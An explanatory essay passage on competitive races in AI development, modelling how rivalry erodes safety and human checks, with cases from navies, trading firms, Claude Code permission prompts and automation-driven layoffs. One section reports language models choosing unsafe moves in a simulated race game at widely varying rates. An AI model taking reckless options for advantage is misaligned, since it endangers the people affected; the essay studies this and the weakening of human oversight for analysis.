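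*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) likewise describes the race to superintelligence as a trust dilemma, another name for a stag hunt. This is good news only if both governments see the danger. Suppose the United States puts p at 20% and China puts it at 5%. China would then build regardless of what the United States did, and the United States, knowing this, would build too. A reader of the essay added that individual leaders might hope superintelligence would save them from dying of old age. That would make winning more valuable to them, so the danger would have to be greater before they agreed to wait.

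The three tables also assume equal rivals. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, let one state lead and assume that racing brings a 15% risk of catastrophe. Both states race if they are nearly level and have little fear of losing control, and both pause if they fear it enough. For some values in between, the leader pauses, because it will probably win anyway, while the laggard races alone for a small chance of overtaking. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, another model of rival states, gives more reason for hope about laggards. If they are only moderately hostile, or not very capable, they do not use a risky technology until they have caught up.

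### The Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman model

A real developer can choose something between testing fully and rushing, such as skipping a tenth of its tests. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, let each team choose any level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Each team also has a capability, c, drawn uniformly from 0 to a maximum μ. The team with the highest c − s builds the AI first. Its AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

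A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works. Here e stands for enmity, or how much a team minds losing. At e = 0 the team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose all the teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the second team can overtake only with a safety level below s − Δ. Overtaking would therefore bring it just under s − Δ, while losing brings it (1 − e)s. The two are equal when

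s − Δ = (1 − e)s, which gives s = Δ/e.

In equilibrium, where no team can gain by changing its choice alone, the leader's safety level is Δ/e. With less safety, the leader would take extra risk without gaining anything, and with more, it would lose the race. If Δ is larger than e, the leader chooses total safety.

If the leader has capability 1.5, the rival has 1.2, and e = 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of (1.5 − 1.2)/0.5 = 0.6, so the chance of disaster is 40%. If the leader chose 0.8 instead, the rival would get a payoff of 0.4 by losing but almost 0.5 by cutting its own safety to just under 0.5 and winning. The chance of disaster for other values is as follows.

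| Leader's advantage (Δ) | e = 0.3 | e = 0.5 | e = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 67% | 80% | 90% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 40% | 70% |
| 0.6 | 0% | 0% | 40% |

When the teams are tied (Δ = 0), the winner takes no precautions, even if the teams only slightly mind losing. Either team can win by being a little less careful than the other, so both keep cutting precautions until none are left.

### Why knowing more about rivals can raise the danger

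Armstrong and colleagues also work out the average chance of disaster when teams know less. For e = 1 and capabilities between 0 and 2, their formulas give these figures:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| No capabilities, not even its own | 0% | 60.0% |
| Only its own capability | 33.3% | 66.7% |
| Every team's capability | 41.7% | 67.2% |

When two teams know nothing, each has an even chance of winning. If one cuts its safety from 100% to 98%, its chance of winning rises by one percentage point. But in the half of cases it would have won anyway, it now faces a 2% risk of disaster. This cancels the gain, so the team has no reason to start cutting safety.

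A team that knows only its own capability cuts safety if it is weak, because it will probably lose otherwise. This limits the danger, since a weak team wins only when its rival is also weak. If both teams know each other's capabilities, two strong teams will also cut safety when they are close. Suppose their capabilities are 1.9 and 1.8. If each knows only its own, the stronger team chooses a safety level of 0.95, and the chance of disaster is 5%. If each knows both, the stronger team responds to its narrow lead of 0.1 by cutting safety much further, and the chance rises to 90%. When the gap is wide, knowing both capabilities can reduce the risk. With capabilities of 1.9 and 0.5, it lowers the chance of disaster from 5% to zero. In these examples, the information raises the risk on average, because the increase in close races outweighs the reduction in uneven ones, but it can lower the average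 risk when enmity and μ are both low.

This result depends on the assumption that the team with the best score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, add luck, so that a team with a slightly lower score still has a fair chance of winning. Cutting safety then improves a team's chances less, even when its rivals are close. They find that when small leads decide the race, it is more dangerous for teams to know everyone's capability than to know only their own, and that otherwise it is safer. Small leads probably matter more when developers are improving a familiar design than when they are exploring an idea that may not work.

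Ignorance of a rival's progress can also cause a race. In the late 1950s the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in intercontinental missiles, and the United States hurried to build its own. By the time it discovered the mistake in 1961, it had 40 and the Soviet Union had 4, according to Emery-Xu and colleagues.

### Careful and careless developers over many rounds

Armstrong's teams choose their safety level once, whereas *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) divides the race into rounds. A safe developer pays a cost in each round and moves at speed 1. An unsafe one avoids the cost and moves at a faster speed, v, but risks a setback that wipes out its gains. Some developers are always safe and some always unsafe. Others, called conditionally safe, start safe and then copy their opponent's last move. Developers tend to imitate whoever earns more, so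 successful strategies spread.

When a large prize is close, the outcome depends mainly on the speed advantage of being unsafe, v, and the chance of a setback, p. If everyone is unsafe, they reach the prize v times as fast but keep it only with probability 1 − p, so they would all be better off being safe if v(1 − p) is less than 1.

When half the developers are safe and half unsafe, an unsafe developer wins the whole prize against a safe opponent and half of it against an unsafe one. A safe developer wins half against a safe opponent and nothing against an unsafe one. Unsafe developers therefore collect three times as much on average, and they collect it v times as fast, so safety spreads only if 3v(1 − p) is less than 1.

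At v = 1.5, these conditions put the thresholds at 33% and 78%. If the chance of a setback is below 33%, developers do best if they all rush. Above 78%, safe behaviour spreads without regulation. Between the two thresholds, they would all gain from acting safely, but unsafe behaviour spreads anyway. Han and colleagues conclude that regulation helps in this middle range and may do harm below it. Their conclusion is based only on the developers' gains and losses, and a public that shared the danger might want regulation at risks far below 33%. When the prize is many rounds away, steady income matters more than finishing first, and the safe and conditionally safe strategies do better.

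### People in a simulated race

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, turned a similar model into a game for money, which 340 people recruited online completed. Each played a company racing against one competitor. In every round, each player chose either Safe, which moved them one step, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps. Unsafe also paid more immediately, earning 2.4 units instead of 1 against a safe competitor and 2 instead of 0.6 against an unsafe one. The game lasted at least five rounds and had a 20% chance of ending after each round from the fifth onward, for an average of nine rounds.

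Whoever had moved further won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split it. But a winner could suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback was the fraction of the winner's choices that were unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

Over nine rounds, two players who always chose Safe would get 59 units each. Two who always chose Unsafe could expect about 61 units each in the 10% group, 27 in the 60% group and 7 in the 90% group. Players still had an incentive to choose Unsafe occasionally. Even in the 90% group, a player who did so once against a competitor who always chose Safe would win the prize at a 10% risk, and could expect about 99 units.

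From the second round on, participants chose Unsafe 64% of the time in the 10% group and 56% in each of the others. The researchers had predicted that people would be more careful at 90% than at 60%, but the difference was negligible (0.03 standard deviations). People's appetite for risk in a separate gambling task did not predict their choices either. The 10% group was less careful than the other two by about a third of a standard deviation. However, the researchers added that group later, and 69% of its members were South African, compared with 23% of the 60% group, so the maximum risk may not explain the whole difference.

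The competitor's last move was the best predictor of whether a participant chose Unsafe. The odds were about 2.4 times as high after an unsafe move by the competitor as after a safe one. The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about a third higher for each step the participant was behind, but this was barely statistically significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. When only the participant had just chosen Unsafe, the estimated odds were lower for each step behind.

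Fernández Domingos and Han looked for these patterns only after their predictions had failed, and they warn that the patterns do not show cause and effect. Every participant had a competitor, so the experiment cannot measure how much more careful people would have been without one. It better supports the idea that people become careless when their competitors are careless than the idea that competition itself makes them careless.

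### Language models in the same race

*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues, August 2026) compared how seven language models and the human participants played the same game. Over the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56% of the time. The models ranged from 17% for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano to 83% for Google's Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 at 22% and Claude Opus 5 at 33%.

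The models' play was also less varied than people's. Grouping similar games together produced eleven patterns of play, all of which occurred among people. GPT-5-nano followed one of three patterns in 95% of its games, and Claude Opus 5 used only two. GPT-5.4-nano took risks at a rate of 54%, close to the human average, but about half of its games fitted none of the patterns. An organisation that tested only how often such a model took risks could wrongly conclude that it behaved like a person.

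It is also unclear how well the models followed the game. The researchers checked this in detail for a small, older model, Qwen2.5-7B. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out how a move changed the state of the race only 22% of the time. When letters replaced the words "safe" and "unsafe", the story framing the game changed this model's choices under one assignment of letters but not the other. The seven models in the comparison may have understood more. Still, the variation in their choices suggests that a company delegating such decisions to AI could get cautious or reckless ones depending on which model it bought.

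### What safety really costs

In all these models, safety takes extra time or money. AI researchers call this the safety tax or alignment tax, and measure it in several ways. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) defines it as the drop in a model's reasoning performance after safety training. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) distinguishes the data or computing power needed to reach a given level of safety from the capability lost in the process. Neither paper's measures include testing time, such as the months a navy spends on trials at sea.

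Developers can sometimes make a model safer without giving up much. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of research on testing AI, concludes that the evidence does not justify assuming that safety always makes a model less useful. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) describes a method that adds synthetic text to a model's training data, with only a marginal effect on the model's general abilities. It also notes that developers are more likely to adopt safety methods that are cheap and simple. However, *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) takes the closure of safety teams at major AI laboratories as a sign that developers in the race are minimising what they give up for safety. Closures are indirect evidence, since a laboratory can move the same work to other teams.

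If the Armstrong model is changed so that each unit of safety reduces speed by k units instead of 1, the leader's safety becomes Δ/(ke). With a lead of 0.3 and e = 1, halving k from 1 to 0.5 cuts the chance of disaster from 70% to 40%. If safety helped a product win, no team would have a reason to cut it. A commenter in *AI arms race*, an online discussion of the model, argued similarly that an AI needs some safety to work in the real world. This is convincing for faults that customers notice every day, but less so for a fault that appears only in a crisis at sea, after the navy has bought the system.

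### Disasters that harm only the careless

*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) points out that Armstrong's model assumes a disaster hits everyone equally, so a team that stays behind gets no protection from its own caution. Suppose instead that a disaster ruins only the careless winner, and the loser keeps 1 − e whatever happens. The team behind stops gaining from overtaking when s − Δ = 1 − e, so the leader can choose a safety level of Δ + 1 − e, up to 1. In the earlier example, with a lead of 0.3 and e = 0.5, the leader's safety level rises from 0.6 to 0.8 and the chance of disaster halves to 20%.

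At e = 1 nothing changes, because losing is worth nothing either way. This may be why Han and colleagues found the same three ranges whether setbacks were personal or shared, since the loser of their short race gets almost nothing. Having disasters fall on those who cause them therefore helps only if losing is still worth something. Both conditions may hold for a software company that loses its customers' records, but not for two navies that start a war by mistake, because both navies suffer regardless of which one was careless.

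### Rivals who meet again and talk

In the prisoner's dilemma above, a navy that breaks a promise to test gains 2 points once (5 instead of 3). If its rival then rushes in every later round, the navy loses 2 points each time (1 instead of 3). Keeping the promise is therefore the better choice if the navy expects more than one further round and values future points as much as present ones. This reason for restraint applies to companies that release new models every few months, but not to a state that expects one victory to settle everything.

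In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms that can change speed at any time while safety research advances at a steady pace. Once the more advanced firm's AI gets ahead of the safety research, a disaster that would end both firms' profits becomes possible. The firms can race, or they can pace themselves, with the leader waiting for safety research or its rival to catch up. In the equilibria the paper focuses on, only racing is stable when the risk is low. At moderate risk either racing or pacing can last, much as in the stag hunt, and at high risk only pacing can. Faster safety research and more patient firms also favour pacing.

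Information about rivals makes restraint easier in Fudenberg and Koh's model, the opposite of its effect in Armstrong's. Armstrong's teams choose only once, so learning that they are close just gives them a reason to cut safety. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can respond to what they learn. If firms can hide their newest systems for a while, one that breaks its restraint can build a larger lead before its rival notices, so cheating is more tempting. Their model suggests that AI companies make restraint harder by keeping their stronger models unreleased.

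Even in a stag hunt, the south's promise to test needs backing that the north can check. A southern navy that secretly plans to rush would still want the north to test, because it then gets 2 instead of 1, so it would promise to test either way. In the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, a firm that credibly commits to caution leads its competitors to slow down too, whereas in chicken the same commitment would encourage them to speed up.

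## Why human checks are removed when machines are faster

The models above reduce safety to a single number, but in practice much of the choice is whether to keep human checks. The southern navy in the strait delegated more and more to its system and eventually stopped requiring its officers' confirmation.

There are three usual arrangements. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each action the machine proposes before it happens. With a human on the loop, the machine acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With a human out of the loop, nobody can intervene before the action takes effect.

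A person's formal role can differ from the control they actually have. An officer with two seconds to veto a missile launch is formally on the loop but has almost no chance of using the veto. An analyst in the loop who approves every target an AI system proposes adds very little oversight.

### How one approval sets the pace

Before the south bought its system, an officer needed 90 seconds to classify a contact. Confirmation by a second officer would have added 20 seconds, or 18% of the 110-second total. The system classifies a contact in 2 seconds, so the same confirmation now takes up 91% of a 22-second total. Making the system ten times faster would reduce the total only to 20.2 seconds. Almost all the time the navy could still save is therefore in the confirmation, even though it takes no longer than before.

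Human checks cause longer delays when contacts arrive faster than officers can confirm them. If six contacts arrive each minute and one officer can confirm three, the backlog grows by three a minute. After ten minutes, 30 contacts are waiting, and the newest will wait another ten minutes. A second officer would prevent the backlog but wouldn't make each check faster. Each contact would still wait 20 seconds, during which a missile flying at 300 metres per second covers 6 kilometres.

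The navy could also have an officer confirm only recommendations to fire. If one contact in 50 leads to such a recommendation, the average delay per contact falls from 20 seconds to 0.4. This keeps a person at the most dangerous step, although each confirmation there still takes 20 seconds.

### Wages and added errors

Delay is one of three pressures to remove a human check. Another is the cost of the reviewer's wages, which matters even when nobody is in a hurry. Suppose a reviewer paid $60 an hour spends a minute on each document an AI system drafts and catches half of its errors, and each error caught saves the firm $50. If 10% of documents contain an error, the check is worth $2.50 per document and costs $1. If only 2% do, it is worth 50 cents and still costs $1, so the firm would drop it even without competitors. A competitor that has already dropped its own check and cut its prices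 adds to the pressure.

The remaining pressure arises when the person adds more errors than they remove. The southern system mislabels 30 of every 1,000 contacts. Suppose the officer corrects half of those errors but also wrongly overrules 1% of the 970 correct labels. The officer removes 15 errors and adds about 10, leaving about 25. If a better system mislabels only 10, the officer removes 5 errors and again adds about 10, leaving about 15, which is more than the machine would make alone. At these rates of correcting and overruling, the officer increases the total number of errors once the system's error rate is below about 2%.

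A count of errors treats them all alike, but mistaking a drone for a missile may start a war, while mistaking a fishing boat for a drone may only waste some fuel. An officer who adds ten harmless errors and prevents one disastrous one is therefore worth keeping, even though the total rises.

Chess provides decades of evidence about this third pressure. IBM's Deep Blue beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, and a year later Kasparov played another grandmaster in a match where both could consult computers. In 2005, two American amateurs using three computers won an online tournament open to any combination of people and machines, finishing ahead of grandmasters who also had computers. They were skilled at choosing which positions to examine and which program to trust. At a similar tournament in 2014, teams of people and programs won 53 games and programs alone won 42, Kevin Kelly reported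 in *Wired*, though these totals are weak evidence unless both groups played the same number of games. Programs have since become so strong that a person who overrules one usually makes the move worse. In top correspondence chess, where players can use any program and take days over a move, nearly every game now ends in a draw.

People seem to have kept improving the play of chess machines for perhaps fifteen years after the machines became superhuman. So an organisation can't conclude that its staff are useless merely because its software outperforms them. Chess players could see when their help stopped making a difference, because every game has a result and they play thousands. A navy has no such record for missile attacks, so it could remove its officers too early or keep them too long without finding out.

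Wharton's *Why Adding a Human Doesn't Automatically Make AI Better* describes a study of hundreds of radiologists by the economist Alex Moehring and colleagues. Radiologists with an AI diagnostic tool did about as well as those without it, although the tool alone outperformed roughly three-quarters of the radiologists. They gave its predictions too little weight and overlooked that it often relied on the same information they did. Moehring suggests automating the cases in which the AI is confident and giving doctors the harder ones, which would remove some human checks and make the others more useful.

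### Why people stop checking carefully

Many people make the opposite mistake from those radiologists and rely too heavily on automated systems. This tendency, called automation bias, leads them to miss problems the system did not flag or to follow its advice when it is wrong. Qi and Wang (2026), in *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration*, review research that found both kinds of mistake, including a 2023 study in which incorrect AI outputs led radiologists away from correct diagnoses they would otherwise have made.

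Better AI can make the bias worse. Fabrizio Dell'Acqua asked 181 professional recruiters to judge 44 job applications for mathematical ability. Those with high-quality AI became careless and made worse decisions than those with low-quality AI or none, according to the writer Ethan Mollick, quoted in Collins (2024), *Human-AI collaboration*. Qi and Wang's mathematical model offers one possible explanation. In the model, a worker divides limited time between taking care over each project and finishing more projects. A worker who judges the AI accurately gets more done as it improves, but one who overrates it becomes less careful too quickly, and over some range of AI capability, a better AI reduces the total amount of successful work.

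Claude Code, an Anthropic agent that writes and runs software, used to ask its user's permission for individual commands. Users approved 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of the commands were probably safe, so the high approval rate does not prove carelessness. Stronger evidence comes from a controlled study, for which Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 testers who knew that someone was evaluating them but not on what. Partway through each session, one request was swapped for a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

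The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than ordinary users. Anthropic also published the figures to explain why it was replacing most of these requests with an automated check, which gave it a reason to emphasise human failings. But its users had also been giving up the requests, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with them switched off. According to The Decoder, an earlier Anthropic study found that new users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and that users allowed the agent more autonomy as they gained experience. The interruptions were enough to make these developers give up a check, even without pressure from a rival.

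Users scrutinise some requests more than others. They reject 39% of Claude Code's plans for a whole piece of work, compared with 3% of single commands. An organisation may get closer scrutiny by asking people to make a few important decisions instead of hundreds of small ones.

### Why careful checking costs more as AI improves

Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon (2025) of the Wharton School found that paying people to check AI's work carefully becomes more expensive for an employer as the AI becomes more reliable. They call this the human–AI contracting paradox.

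Suppose checking an item properly takes a worker $1 worth of effort and catches any error. The employer cannot see the effort, so it pays a reward, R, for each item that turns out to be correct. If the AI errs with probability p, a worker who approves everything unread still earns the reward with probability 1 − p. Checking raises that probability to 1, which adds p × R to the worker's expected reward. The worker therefore checks only if p × R is at least $1, so R must be at least $1/p. That is $10 per item at an error rate of 10%, $100 at 1% and $1,000 at 0.1%. The employer pays this on almost every item, because almost every item is correct even without checking.

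Yin, Su and Li (2026) prove in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* that if pay depends only on accuracy, the payment needed to keep people checking grows without limit as AI errors become rarer, whatever formula is used. It may grow more slowly than 1/p, where p is the error rate. According to Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, a rational manager may respond by delaying the better AI, choosing a less reliable one that keeps people alert, or relying on the AI entirely and accepting occasional failures. Competition makes the first two options harder to choose.

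Yin and colleagues' remedy is to plant errors. If 5% of items contain a planted error and the worker gets $20 for correcting each one, checking earns an average of $1 per item (0.05 × $20), however rarely the AI itself makes mistakes. Airports similarly project images of fake weapons onto the screens of baggage scanners. The method works only if workers cannot tell planted errors from real ones, and a navy could hardly plant a false missile on the radar of a ship in a crisis. Planting errors also does not reduce the delay that human checks cause.

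The calculation assumes that money is people's only reason to check. A ship's officer who fails to notice a missile may die, which is a stronger motive than a bonus. But a motivated officer still gets tired, and even a frightened one may stop expecting errors after 1,000 correct labels.

### The race for speed in financial markets

Machines have replaced human approval most completely in financial trading. People on trading floors and at desks handled most transactions into the early 2000s, but markets are now almost entirely electronic (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021, *Quantifying the high-frequency trading "arms race"*). Much of the software follows simple rules and uses no AI, but it reacts to prices at superhuman speed. The move to electronic trading has also lowered costs for investors.

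The economists Budish, Cramton and Shim have a model of why trading firms keep competing on speed after machines have become faster than every human trader. Suppose ten equally fast firms trade a share, and one of them has posted an offer to sell. News arrives that makes the offer £2 too cheap. The other nine race to buy, while the seller races to cancel. The exchange handles one message at a time, so one firm wins even if all ten react at the same instant. The seller loses £2 nine times out of ten, an average of £1.80. It also gives up the 20p it could have expected to make, on average, as one of the racers if another firm had posted the offer. It will therefore post offers only if it can recover the full £2 by charging ordinary investors slightly worse prices. With 100 firms the two amounts would be £1.98 and 2p, which still add up to £2, so more competition would not help investors.

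If one firm then becomes slightly faster than the rest, it wins every race and earns £2 instead of 20p until the others buy the same equipment. The firms face the same prisoner's dilemma as the two trading desks.

Budish and colleagues tested the model on two investments that track the same index of American shares, one traded in Chicago and the other in New York. When their prices diverge, a trader can profit by buying the cheaper one and selling the other. As traders got faster, the typical opportunity shrank from 97 milliseconds in 2005 to 7 in 2011, but the profit from each hardly changed. The researchers estimated the total profit from this one pair at about $75 million a year.

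Aquilina and colleagues measured such races across a whole market. Ordinary trading records omit attempts to trade or cancel that came too late, so the researchers obtained every message sent to the London Stock Exchange about 350 large companies over nine weeks in 2015. There was an average of 537 races a day for shares in each of the 100 largest companies. The winner was typically ahead by 5 to 10 millionths of a second, and the average prize was about £2. Six firms won 82% of the races. The researchers estimated that ending the races would reduce investors' cost of trading by 17%, and that about $5 billion a year was at stake in the world's stock markets.

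A person takes about 200 milliseconds to react to a flash of light, at least 20,000 times the usual winning margin in these trading races, so no firm could win them if a person had to approve each trade. But the races made up only about 22% of trading volume. Firms also automated much of the rest, probably more to save on wages and trading costs than to avoid human delay.

### The Flash Crash and Knight Capital

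On 6 May 2010 an American fund manager wanted to sell 75,000 share-index contracts. According to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, the trader could have negotiated a single large sale or managed the selling personally, but chose a program that sold 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. Under such a rule, the program's sales can add to trading volume, which makes it sell more. If 10,000 contracts change hands in a minute, the program sells 900. If fast traders then pass the same contracts back and forth until volume reaches 30,000, it sells 2,700, even though no new investor wants to buy.

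Prices collapsed within minutes. At 2:45:28 p.m. an automatic safeguard at the Chicago exchange CME stopped trading in the contract for five seconds. Selling pressure eased, buyers returned and prices began to recover, while the program kept selling until 2:51, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. Regulators took almost five months to produce their full findings, which the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* page dates to 30 September. In 2015 American prosecutors charged another suspect, the British trader Navinder Sarao, with placing deceptive orders that had contributed to the crash.

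Knight Capital's trading accident on 1 August 2012 began with human error. The firm, which handled about a tenth of trading in American shares, was preparing its software for a new stock exchange programme. A technician failed to copy the new code to one of eight servers, and nobody checked the work. This reactivated an old function on that server. The function had originally stopped when a counter showed that an order was complete, but Knight had moved the counter in 2005 without retesting it. In 45 minutes the server turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades, about 1,500 a second, and Knight lost more than $460 million, according to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013).

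Knight had humans on the loop, but their ability to intervene was of little use while they did not know what was wrong. Its systems sent staff 97 emails mentioning the error before the market opened, but these were not designed as alerts and nobody acted on them. At the opening, senior staff saw the unwanted shares piling up, but their monitoring tool did not display the firm's limits and could not stop the orders. The first attempted repair made things worse because staff removed the new code from the seven servers that were working.

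The Knight case is weaker evidence that competition removes checks. Knight had less than a month between the SEC's approval of the exchange programme and its launch, but the SEC blamed missing controls and procedures rather than haste. A second technician's review would have delayed the launch very little.

### What halts and auctions can fix

A trading halt interrupts a spiral in which programs react to one another. The blog Misunderstood Finance (2010) quotes a response in which CME credited its five-second pause with giving traders time to enter, change or cancel orders. CME was praising its own safeguard, but the timing of the recovery supports its claim. A halt does not remove the reward for being fastest, and it cannot repair a faulty program inside one firm. That problem requires automatic limits at the firm itself, and Knight violated an SEC rule that required such controls in 2012.

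Budish and colleagues propose frequent batch auctions to end the race for speed. An exchange would collect orders for, say, a tenth of a second and then execute them together at a single price. A firm that is 10 millionths of a second faster would benefit only if news arrived in the last 10 millionths of a second before an auction, which is one ten-thousandth of the time. Otherwise firms would have to compete on price. They also expect batching to make small flash crashes less likely, because more firms would be willing to post large offers. Batching would not have stopped Knight's faulty server, and a tenth of a second is too short for a person to approve a trade.

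Exchanges, regulators and courts are still deciding how much speed to allow. In 2026 an American appeals court rejected the trading firm Citadel's challenge to an options market run by the exchange IEX, in a dispute over 350 millionths of a second, according to Markets Media's *Appeals Court Denies Citadel's Petition Against IEX Options* (2026). In April 2026 the German exchange Eurex changed how it monitors traders' messages, and market participants expected the change to end a disputed technique for gaining speed, according to Global Trading's *Eurex's frames-to-packet switch amounts to a CST ban, sources say*.

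All these remedies depend on someone with authority over every competitor. An exchange can stop all its traders at once, so none falls behind its rivals by pausing. A regulator can demand records, fine a firm or exclude it from the market. Exchanges can also cancel trades, as they did with thousands after the Flash Crash. When Knight failed, its competitors kept trading.

Rival states have no exchange through which all their actions pass, and nobody can cancel a missile strike afterwards. They can agree on limits, but each must judge for itself whether the other is complying. If the southern navy paused its systems for five seconds, it could not be sure that the north had paused too, and a missile already in flight would come 1.5 kilometres closer.

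## Adoption by companies and civilian governments

Companies can cut their wage bills by replacing staff with AI. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) argues that competing firms will replace more people than is good for the firms themselves. Laid-off workers have less to spend, so sales fall across the industry. A firm that automates keeps all the wages it saves, while its rivals bear most of the lost sales.

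### How the layoff trap works

The model has one industry of identical firms, and each firm chooses the share of its tasks, α, to hand over to AI. The result depends on four quantities:

- s is the saving per automated task, meaning the worker's wage minus the cost of the AI.
- ℓ is the demand loss, meaning the spending that the industry loses for each automated task. It is smaller if displaced workers soon find other income, or if they never bought much from the industry.
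- N is the number of firms.
- k is the friction, meaning how quickly automation gets more expensive as a firm moves from its easiest tasks to its hardest.

Averaged over all its tasks, a firm's profit changes by sα − ℓᾱ − kα²/2, where ᾱ is the average share automated across the industry. When one firm automates a little more, ᾱ rises by only 1/N as much. The firm therefore keeps going until s − ℓ/N − kα = 0, which gives

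α = (s − ℓ/N)/k.

If all the firms moved together, ᾱ would rise as fast as α, and their joint profit would be highest at

α = (s − ℓ)/k.

When both shares are strictly between 0 and 1, competing firms automate too much by ℓ(1 − 1/N)/k, which grows with the number of firms, N.

In the paper's example, AI does a task for 30% of the wage, displaced workers recover 30% of their lost income, and workers spend half their income on the industry's products. If the wage is $100 per task, s is $70 and ℓ is $35 (half of the $70 in lost income). With k at $100, the formulas give these results:

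| Number of firms | Share of tasks automated | Change in profit per task |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | +$6.13 |
| 2 | 52.5% | +$4.59 |
| 7 | 65% | +$1.63 |
| Very many | 70% | $0 |

A monopolist stops automating at 35% of tasks because it bears all the sales that its automation loses. Firms in a very crowded industry automate twice as much, yet they make no more profit than they would without AI, because lost sales and friction cancel out the entire saving. Their workers lose $49 of income per task, compared with $24.50 under the monopolist.

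Without friction, the result can be a prisoner's dilemma. If s were only $30 and ℓ still $35, every firm would replace all its staff and lose $5 per task.

In the basic model, the formula for how much a competing firm automates does not include its rivals' choices, so each firm automates the same share whatever the others do. Promises of restraint therefore have no effect. Firms automate to save money, not because their rivals force them to. Rivalry becomes a motive only in an extended version in which AI also produces more per task than a person. Each firm then automates further to take customers from the others, but these gains cancel out, and the excess automation grows as AI improves.

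### Which policies help in the model

A tax on each automated task can remove the excess automation if it equals the demand loss that a firm imposes on its rivals, ℓ(1 − 1/N). With seven firms, the tax is $30, and each firm then automates (70 − 30 − 5)/100, or 35%, of its tasks. A universal basic income raises everyone's spending but doesn't change the reward for automating one more task. A tax on profits doesn't change the most profitable choice either, because it takes the same fraction of profit however much a firm automates.

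Retraining narrows the gap by replacing more of the lost income, and giving workers shares in their firms narrows it too. If only five of the seven firms agreed to maximise their joint profit, they would automate 45% of their tasks while the other two stayed at 65%, and each of the five could earn more by leaving. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas warn that a tax in one country could push automation abroad, so governments might have to coordinate too.

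### New jobs, lower prices and a single industry

Their case for a tax depends on displaced workers staying poorer. If AI leads them to better-paid jobs, ℓ becomes negative and competing firms automate too little. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas accept this but point out that displaced workers have usually suffered large, lasting losses of earnings. Past technologies eventually created new kinds of work, so the dispute is mainly about how long that takes.

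The model's treatment of prices is a bigger problem. In the basic model, firms make and sell the same quantity of goods however much they automate, so weaker spending only lowers prices. Anyone whose income has not fallen can then buy more, but the model's totals for wages and profits omit that gain because they are in money terms. The paper concedes a similar point, that its measure understates what consumers gain when AI raises output.

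The result also depends on how broadly an industry is defined. Workers might spend half their income on consumer goods in general, but not on the products of their own bank or call centre. If they spent 5%, ℓ would fall to $3.50, and firms would automate 70% of their tasks when 66.5% would be best. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas reply that looking at a single industry understates the problem, because layoffs in one industry reduce spending in all the others. That is a fair answer, but the model leaves out central banks and governments, which try to counter falls in spending across the whole economy.

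They describe the trap as a vulnerability rather than a crisis already under way. As early signs they cite the payments company Block, which cut nearly half of its 10,000 staff in February 2026, and Salesforce, which replaced 4,000 customer-support workers. Such cases were still rare that winter. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) reports US Census Bureau data in which 2.3% of businesses said AI had increased their employment over the previous six months, 2.0% said it had reduced it, and 95.7% saw no change. These figures count firms rather than workers, so a firm that cut 4,000 jobs, as Block did, would count the same as one that cut a single job. But the answers were similar for large and small firms.

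### How many businesses use AI

The Census Bureau surveys American businesses every two weeks. The share that had used AI in the previous two weeks rose from 17.3% in mid-November 2025 to 24.6% in early October 2026, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. This is fast compared with the adoption of electric motors, but the survey counts a firm as a user even if all it did was have one employee draft an advertisement with a chatbot.

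The result depends heavily on how the question is worded. Until November 2025 the Bureau asked only about AI used in producing goods or services, and about 10% of firms said yes. When it began asking about AI used in any business function, the figure rose to about 18%. In October 2026 the Bureau replaced "AI" with "Super Intelligence" to comply with the president's order, as Willison (2026) explains in *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*. That change hardly affected the national figure, which was 24.2% in the first survey with the new wording and 25.0% in the next.

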